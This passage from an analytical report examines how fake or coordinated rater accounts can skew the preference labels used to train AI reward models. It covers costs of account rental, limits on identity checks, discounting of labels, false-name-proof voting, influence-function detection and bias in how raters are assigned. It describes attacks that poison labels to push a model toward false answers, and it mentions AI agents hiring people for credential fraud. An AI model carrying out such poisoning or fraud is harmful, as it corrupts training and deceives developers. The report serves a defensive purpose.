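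Finding people who will let others use their accounts may not be hard. Idena, an earlier system, verified people with a test that everyone took at the same time, so nobody could take it twice. Some participants then let others use their accounts, at best for pay. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts, according to research that Porcelli cites. The effective number of people would have been at most about 144, however many accounts the system had, even if those entities had equal shares, every account was equally active and each remaining account belonged to a different person.

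Porcelli also cites a marketplace where AI agents hire people for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median of $25. If renting a credential cost that much, credentials for the 348 accounts needed to move a model to first place on Arena without triggering the screening test would cost $8,700, instead of $348 at a dollar each. A company could still afford that. Cryptographers have designed tokens that let a buyer steal the seller's secret, which would make selling riskier, but nobody has yet adapted them to this system.

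An honest credential holder can also let a program do the rating. The Clear Human Web permits this by design, so a token shows that a person vouches for the program, but not that anyone read the two answers. A credential also doesn't show whether separate people are following a common plan.

### What the checks cost honest raters

Identity records can harm workers even if the vendor uses them only for security. Outlier's policy allows it to keep verification data for up to two years after a worker's last interaction, and workers can't change their faces if that data leaks. Workers have sued the labeling company Mercor, alleging that it collected and exposed their personal data (Bindley, 2026, *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*). Data can also spread without a leak. Researchers at Northeastern University found that workplace monitoring platforms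 shared workers' email data with as many as six other companies.

A vendor can reduce the risk by checking fewer people. The random audit of 1,000 pairs described earlier would involve at most 2,000 of the 10,000 accounts, and it can reveal one person who owns a large share of them. The vendor could ask for documents only from the account holders in that sample and delete the documents after recording the result.

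Strict checks also change who can rate. Someone without identity documents can't pass a document check, however good their judgment is. The Clear Human Web would exclude people without a suitable phone and residents of countries outside the EU, including the Kenyan workers who rent Spanish accounts. It would also let a state revoke a resident's identity, which would stop that person from obtaining new tokens. These restrictions would shut out some attackers, but also some people who are the only raters with knowledge of a particular language or place.

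Raters who remain may answer less honestly if they think someone can connect their name to their votes. Suppose 100 people compare two answers about a religious dispute, and 60 prefer A while 40 prefer B. If 8 of the 40 choose A because it seems safer, the count becomes 68 to 32, and the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers rises from 0.41 to 0.75. That error is about 70% as large as the one caused by the person with 20 accounts in the earlier example. It would also be harder to find, because every account would belong to a different, verified person.

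The assumed fifth may be much too high for questions about computer code and too low for questions about a rater's own government or employer. A site could measure the effect by randomly assigning visitors to verify their identity before or after voting and comparing the two groups' votes on the same answers. It would also have to count how many people left when asked to verify, since they may differ from those who stayed.

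## What can training do when nobody knows who is who?

A developer who doesn't know who owns which account can still decide how much each label counts in training. Ordinary training adds up the penalties for all labels with equal weight. If the developer multiplies one label's penalty by 0.2, that label shifts the scores a fifth as far as a label with full weight would.

### Limits, discounts and delays

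The simplest rule is to limit the number of labels per account. This stops one person from dominating through a single account, but it fails when accounts are cheap. Suppose 1,000 honest people supply 50 labels each, and an attacker spreads 200 bad labels over four accounts. The bad labels make up 0.4% of the total. If the developer lowers the limit from 50 labels to five, the honest people supply only 5,000 labels, but the attacker can still supply 200 by opening 36 more accounts, for $36 at a dollar each. The stricter limit discards nine-tenths of the honest feedback and raises the share of bad labels to 3.8%, almost ten times what it was. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) states the general condition that rate limits are effective only if identities have a cost.

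If the developer suspects that certain accounts belong together, it can discount them as a group. Let P be the probability that one person owns all k accounts, and suppose that otherwise they belong to k different people. Each account deserves a weight of 1/k in the first case and 1 in the second, so its average weight is

w = P/k + (1 − P).

In the earlier example, 80 people with one account each split 48 to 32 in favor of answer A, and 20 other accounts all voted for B. The table shows what the reward model learns at different values of P.

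| Probability that one person owns the 20 accounts | Weight of each account | Combined weight of the 20 | Weighted votes, A to B | Gap in favor of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 48 to 52 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 10.5 | 48 to 42.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.145 | 2.9 | 48 to 34.9 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 48 to 33 | 0.37 |

Even a 50% suspicion restores the preference for A. But any total weight between 1 and 20 votes is wrong whether the accounts belong to one person or to 20. At P = 0.9, the accounts get 2.9 votes in total. If one person owns them all, that person gets 2.9 votes instead of one. If they belong to 20 people, those people lose about 17 of their 20 votes, and the model learns to prefer A although most people prefer B.

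Wrongly discounting 20 people reduces the reliability of the average much less than wrongly trusting one person with 20 accounts. Giving each of the 20 accounts a weight of 0.145 raises the effective number of people from 21 to about 78 if one person owns them all, and lowers it from 100 to about 85 if they belong to 20 people. The greater danger is that discounting gives too little weight to a minority whose members really do agree, since they are the people most likely to be mistaken for one person.

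When many groupings are possible, the developer can weight each account by one divided by the size of its group, averaged over the possible groupings using the probabilities from the earlier method for inferring groups. For the three accounts in that example, A and B each get a weight of 0.65 and C gets 0.94. The weights add up to 2.2, the expected number of people behind the accounts.

Discounting labels is less useful on obscure subjects. In the earlier example, 200 bad labels and ten honest ones on the same subject gave the reward model a 0.95 probability of preferring the false answer. If the bad labels come from these 20 accounts and each gets a weight of 0.145, they count as 29 labels, and the probability is still 29/39, or 0.74. The developer could bring it below one half by buying 20 more labels on that subject from people it knows.

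A developer can also wait before using labels from new accounts, which gives it time to investigate them, but this hinders only impatient attackers. In *DSybil*, a defense for recommendation websites, Yu, Shi and colleagues point out that if an account earns trust by casting ten good votes, an attacker's account can cast ten and then cheat. Those votes don't help the site, because it ignores accounts that are still on trial. A labeling vendor could go back and use the labels from the trial period.

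Honest newcomers have to wait too. According to Prost, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that a community where people can easily get new pseudonyms has to distrust its newcomers, which is inefficient. They also showed that a community can avoid this by giving people free pseudonyms that they can't replace. These are much like the credentials that would give each person one pseudonym per site.

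### Voting rules that false names can't manipulate

Another option is to choose a false-name-proof voting rule, under which nobody ever benefits from using more than one identity. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, review what this requirement permits. Majority voting fails because if one person prefers A and two prefer B, the first person can open two extra accounts and win by three votes to two. Picking one voter at random and following that person's choice also fails, because extra accounts raise the chance of being picked.

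With two options, the best false-name-proof rule chooses an option if every voter supports it and otherwise flips a fair coin. If 100 people prefer A and one prefers B, A wins only half the time. With more than two options, the best rule picks two at random, regardless of the votes, and applies the same procedure to those two.

A developer who used this rule for preference labels would discard most of the information in the raters' answers. If every comparison split raters 84 to 16, two raters would agree 73% of the time, about as often as the InstructGPT contractors did. Five raters would be unanimous on about 42% of comparisons, and 20 raters on about 3%. An attacker with one account could also turn any unanimous comparison into a coin flip by disagreeing.

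The result assumes that identities are free and that nobody checks them. For cases where identities have a cost, Conitzer and Yokoo describe a voting rule in which an option's probability of winning rises gradually with its lead. Two tied options each win with probability 0.50, and each vote of lead adds 0.01, so an option that leads by 50 or more is certain to win. Nobody therefore gains by opening another account if that costs more than 1% of what winning is worth to them.

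The drawback of this protection is that the less popular option sometimes wins. An option with a lead of 25 votes loses a quarter of the time. The problem gets worse as the stakes rise. If the outcome is worth $1,000 to an attacker and an account costs $1, one vote can change an option's probability of winning by no more than 0.001, so an option needs a lead of 500 votes to be certain of winning.

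The Bradley–Terry formula also responds gradually to votes, but each vote has the most effect where few people have rated. When labels are split evenly between two answers, one more label for an answer raises its learned probability from 0.50 to 0.545 if there were ten labels before, but only to 0.5005 if there were 1,000.

Alternatively, the developer can collect the votes first and check only some of the voters. Conitzer and Yokoo describe how this would work in a majority vote. The developer counts the losing option's votes and asks that many of the leading option's voters, plus one, for identification. It then removes any accounts that don't respond and starts again with the remaining votes.

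In the running example, B leads by 52 votes to 48, so the developer asks 49 of B's voters for identification. Only 32 of B's 52 votes come from separate people, so at least 17 of the requests go to the person with 20 accounts, who can answer only one of them. After the developer removes the accounts that fail to answer, B has at most 36 votes. The developer then asks 37 of A's voters, all of them respond, and A wins.

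This took 86 requests for 100 accounts because the vote was close. If A had led by 90 to 10, 11 requests would have been enough. But honest people who refuse to identify themselves would lose their votes, and someone with rented documents could answer for several accounts. The method also guarantees only the right winner, but a reward model learns from the size of the lead. With 36 votes for B, the gap would be 0.29 instead of 0.37.

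### Why trust needs a starting point

Many websites base an account's influence on its reputation. A reputation function calculates each account's score from the ratings or endorsements that accounts give one another. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) examined whether any such function could be Sybil-proof, meaning that nobody could improve their position by creating false accounts. According to Prost's summary, no symmetric function can be Sybil-proof, but some asymmetric ones are. Traupman explains that a function is symmetric if relabeling the accounts leaves the scores unchanged, so that a score depends only on an account's links and not on which account it is.

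An attacker can exploit symmetry by copying the whole network. Suppose an honest account has the highest score because hundreds of others endorse it. The attacker creates a false account for every real one and reproduces every endorsement among the false accounts. The copy of the top honest account then has the same pattern of links as the original, so a symmetric function must give it the same score.

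An asymmetric function can avoid this by starting from accounts the operator already trusts. The attacker can copy the links around those accounts but can't make the operator trust the copies. But asymmetry alone is not enough. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) sets out minimum requirements for resisting especially profitable attacks in networks whose members do work for one another.

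The theorem concerns networks of endorsements, but its lesson probably carries over to preference labels. A developer that judges raters only by how well they agree with other raters treats all accounts alike. A large enough set of false accounts can then supply both the votes and the agreement that makes the accounts look reliable. To prevent this, the developer needs some judgments from people it has met, or questions whose answers it knows.

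DSybil, a program by Yu and colleagues, recommends items such as news stories to a user based on other accounts' votes. It starts from that user's own experience and keeps a separate record of trust for each user. Every account begins with no trust.

1. If the accounts that voted for a story have enough trust between them, the program recommends that story. If no story qualifies, it picks one at random.
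2. If Alice finds the story bad, the program halves the trust of every account that voted for it.
3. If she likes a story that the program picked at random, it divides a fixed amount of trust among the voters who had none, then doubles the trust of everyone who voted for it.
4. If she likes a story that already had enough trusted support, the program changes nothing.

The last rule stops false accounts from gaining trust by voting for stories that would have done well anyway. Yu and colleagues show that without this rule, the number of bad recommendations could grow in proportion to the number of false accounts.

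With it, the number grows only with the logarithm. Let M be the largest number of false accounts voting on any story and W the largest number of honest ones. Let p be the share of stories that are good, and let D be the smallest number of honest people with Alice's tastes who together voted for a fraction f of the good stories. Then the expected number of bad recommendations is at most

(1 + 2p)/(p × f) × D × log₂(4(W + M)),

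with the logarithm rounded up. Suppose half of the stories are good, five people cover 60% of the good ones, and up to 1,000 honest people vote on each story. The limit is then about 630 bad recommendations if 100,000 false accounts vote on each story, and 1,200 if ten billion do. Yu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can improve on this rate of growth.

DSybil's designers tested the recommendation program on a year of votes from the news site Digg, where stories had an average of 1,239 voters. With ten billion false voters added to each story, about 12% of the recommendations a user received were bad. If the user had already used the program for a month when the attack began, about 4% were bad.

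These guarantees depend on conditions that rating work rarely meets. Alice has to judge each recommended story truthfully, and every story has to be either good or bad. Other people have to share her tastes and stay on the site long enough to earn her trust, and a few of them have to vote on many stories. On Digg, fewer than five people with Alice's tastes could cover 60% of the stories, but if all users had voted equally often, it would have taken at least 240, and the bound would be about 50 times higher.

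A limit on labels per account therefore weakens a defense like DSybil, because it restricts the long-serving, active people whose records are most useful. To adapt DSybil, a developer would also need a trusted reviewer to take Alice's place and keep checking labels.

Clone-robust alignment addresses duplicate answers, not duplicate accounts. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the standard way of fitting a reward model can give different results if someone adds near-copies of an answer to the data. It proposes weighting answers according to how similar they are to other answers. This doesn't correct for one person using 20 accounts to vote on the same two answers, because the extra accounts add votes but no new answers.

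### Finding bad labels without identifying anyone

A developer can leave identity aside and look for the labels that damage the model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, did this with a small set of trusted comparisons. For each training label, they estimated how the reward model's error on the trusted comparisons would change if that label counted slightly more. The estimate is

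influence = −g_trusted · H⁻¹ · g_label.

g_label lists how the label's penalty changes with each model parameter, and g_trusted lists the same for the total penalty on the trusted comparisons. H measures how sharply the training loss curves, which determines how far the parameters would move. A positive result means the label makes the model worse at predicting the trusted judgments. By compressing these lists, the researchers could process 100,000 labels in about 11 hours, compared with 29 hours for an earlier method.

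One test of the method used 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, with 6.56% of the labels changed to favor longer answers. A changed label scored as more harmful than an unchanged one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For labels changed to favor flattery, the figure was 71%.

They then looked for errors in the original dataset by having people review the 100 labels that the method ranked as most harmful and 100 chosen at random.

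| Labels reviewed | Wrong | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ranked as most harmful | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| 100 chosen at random | 13 | 69 | 18 |

The labels the method selected were wrong more than three times as often as randomly chosen ones, so it is a good way to choose labels for review. But a developer who deleted all 100 selected labels without checking them would remove 38 correct labels along with 47 wrong ones.

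The trusted comparisons also have to resemble the problem. As few as 50 were enough to detect the preference for length, but when the researchers took them from a different dataset, the detection rate fell from 80% to 62%. A developer who has never heard of the attacker's invented animal won't have trusted comparisons about it. Honest raters with unusual tastes are also at risk, because any label that conflicts with the trusted judgments can look harmful. The developer could look for bad accounts by averaging the scores of each account's labels, which should be less noisy than judging labels one by one, but Min, Lee and colleagues tested only individual labels.

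### Weighting raters by their estimated reliability

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates a Dawid–Skene table of error rates for each rater's labels, which can be answer A, answer B or a tie. A rater's reliability is their average probability of giving the right label. The method uses these estimates to choose the more probable answer in each comparison and drops any comparisons it labels as ties.

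The remaining comparisons count for more when reliable raters agree. If the raters who chose A have a share P of the total reliability of those who expressed a preference, the agreement score is

s = 1 + P × log₂(P) + (1 − P) × log₂(1 − P),

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The program converts this score into a weight of (tanh(s) + 1)/2 and multiplies the comparison's DPO penalty by it. With five equally reliable raters, a unanimous comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a comparison that splits three to two gets 0.51. The weighting is thus quite mild. Dropping comparisons may matter more, since the share classified as ties rose from 12% to 29% in one dataset and from 12% to 32% in the other.

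The next table shows how often the trained models' answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on the ArenaHard benchmark.

| Training data | Model | DPO alone | DPO with reliability estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 35.0% | 36.7% |
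| HelpSteer2 | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 74.8% | 76.9% |

Only the first improvement is statistically significant. The method helped more with SimPO, another way of training on pairs. Without the method, SimPO training on HelpSteer2 cut the Llama model's win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. With it, the win rate was 26.1%, still lower than before any preference training.

HelpSteer2 has no rater IDs, so the researchers used each annotation's position in the record instead. They treated all the first annotations as one rater, the second as another, and so on up to six. The six positions had estimated reliabilities between 0.48 and 0.70, which suggests that position carried some information. But a position may contain labels from many people, and one person's labels may appear in several positions. This approach might improve training on average, but it can't reveal a duplicate account or reduce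 one person's influence.

Even with real IDs, reliability weighting can reward a coordinated group. Raters who always agree can look unusually accurate, as in the earlier example of three copying accounts among ten, and the program then gives their answers more weight than the honest majority's. The developer should therefore discount suspected groups before estimating reliability, because otherwise a group may determine which answers the estimates treat as correct.

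The estimates can also be unfair to newcomers. In MultiPref, which has 227 raters, the lowest reliability scores belonged mostly to people who had labeled very few comparisons. Their scores were low because the program had too little data on them, not because they had rated badly.

### What it costs to remove raters

Removing unreliable people can change which opinions the model learns, so it is not necessarily safer than weighting them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied this with PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They measured how much each person's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and divided this by the variation among random sets of that person's scores. A ratio near 1 means the person's scores within a theme vary about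 as much as a random set of their scores.

The half of raters with lower ratios scored prompts 13.19 points higher on average than the other half, so removing inconsistent raters makes the data stricter. In Ghafouri and colleagues' simulated panels of five, removing these raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In a more detailed comparison with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half did so on 11. Panels of five also vary by chance, so a developer who repeats this test should compare the result with what happens when a random half of the raters is removed.

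The consistency measure may favor strict raters. A rater who gives 90 to every prompt about weapons looks perfectly consistent, while one who gives 90 to a request for bomb-making instructions and 10 to a question about the history of artillery looks inconsistent, despite having paid more attention to the prompts.

The raters' average ratios formed a continuous range with no gap in the middle, so any cutoff between good and bad raters would separate people who are much alike. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained little of the difference between raters, so a developer couldn't use them to screen for consistency when hiring. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether removing or discounting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

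One recommendation is to give raters 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person. For example, repeating 5% of a project's 10,000 annotations adds $250 to a cost of $5,000. This many repeats is enough to catch someone who clicks at random. But with 20 items, the margin of error on a self-agreement rate of 80% is about 18 percentage points either way, so a developer shouldn't dismiss anyone over a small difference.

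The same caution applies to suspected duplicates. If a developer deletes a group of accounts that turn out to be separate people, it removes whatever preferences those people shared. The developer can measure the group's effect by training the reward model with and without it and comparing the scores. If the scores barely change, the developer can wait for better evidence before deciding, but a large change justifies a proper identity check.

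### How honest raters can still produce a slanted model

These methods all look for false, careless or coordinated raters. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that a model can end up slanted even if every rater is a separate person who answers truthfully. In the paper's scenario, whoever assigns the work uses raters' past judgments to predict their answers and decides who judges which items.

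Suppose Alice is quick to call medical answers unsafe, and Bob is quick to call political answers unsafe. Someone who wants a cautious model can give a medical answer to Alice and a political one to Bob, while someone who wants a permissive model can do the opposite. Either way, Alice and Bob each judge one answer, so an audit that counts labels per person shows nothing unusual.

Liu and colleagues tested this on existing ratings. In one dataset, 48 people had scored how hazardous the traffic situations were in 1,356 short videos.

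1. A program learned each person's habits from their ratings of 288 videos.
2. It predicted how each person would rate 288 other videos, without seeing their actual ratings.
3. It assigned three people to each of those videos and 18 videos to each person, choosing the assignment with the highest total predicted rating. In a separate run it chose the lowest.
4. The researchers looked up the real ratings that the assigned people had given and trained an image model on them.
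5. They compared its scores on new videos with those of models trained after random assignments.

On a 100-point scale, the upward assignment raised the model's hazard scores by 3.58 points and the downward assignment lowered them by 3.46. The share of videos that the model classed as highly hazardous rose by 12.5 percentage points under the upward assignment and fell by 9.5 under the downward one. The upward assignment increased the model's squared prediction error by 16%, but the downward assignment increased it by only about 1%, so a developer who checked accuracy alone would probably miss the downward assignment.

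General strictness doesn't affect this, because everyone rates 18 videos and a harsh rater adds the same amount of harshness whichever videos they rate. The program can gain only from people who are harsher about some kinds of video than others. When the researchers kept each person's past ratings but shuffled which videos they belonged to, the difference between the upward and downward models fell from 7.04 points to about zero.

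Results for text were mixed. Liu and colleagues used DICES, a dataset of judgments about whether a chatbot's replies were unsafe, and tried to make a language model flag more replies. The table compares the result with the average of six random assignments.

| Test | People | Judgments used for training | Change in share of replies flagged, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
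| 350 conversations, first split | 104 | 312 | +63.1 | 48.5 to 76.7 |
| 350 conversations, second split | 104 | 312 | +5.0 | 0.05 to 12.7 |
| 990 conversations, smaller test | 144 | 432 | +8.9 | 5.0 to 13.1 |
| 990 conversations, larger test | 144 | 1,296 | +6.1 | −2.6 to 14.1 |

The first two tests used the same people and method on different selections of conversations, but one effect was more than ten times as large as the other. In the largest test, an earlier comparison with only two random assignments had given a change of −5.5 points. Models trained after different random assignments also disagreed on 13% of replies in that test. With three judgments per reply, the choice of raters can greatly affect the result even when nobody is trying to influence it.

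Setting some assignments in advance by a rule that ignores past judgments is a partial remedy. When such a rule set half of them in the video experiment, the difference between the upward and downward models fell from 7.04 points to 2.76, with no loss of ratings. A vendor could assign the other half flexibly to suit raters' languages, expertise and working hours.

Other remedies were less dependable. The researchers sorted the videos into four groups by content and required each person to rate a set number from each group. This reduced the difference to 4.99 points, compared with 6.54 when the groups were arbitrary. The same approach did not clearly reduce the difference for text. Adjusting the finished model's scores to match a separate set of ratings removed part of the effect on the videos, but the amount depended on the type of adjustment.

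These simulations used existing ratings and don't show that any vendor has assigned work this way, though a vendor would have the information to do so. The program worked better with more of each person's history, with a difference of 2.31 points after 16 past ratings, 4.91 after 64 and 7.04 after 288. A developer also needs a stable record of each rater's judgments to find duplicate accounts, so the same record can serve both purposes.

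Neither an exact count of raters nor a limit on labels per person would reveal this kind of influence. Liu and colleagues recommend that audits also record the rule for assigning work and the information available to whoever applied it. A developer that buys labels could ask its vendor for both, or do the random part of the assignment itself.
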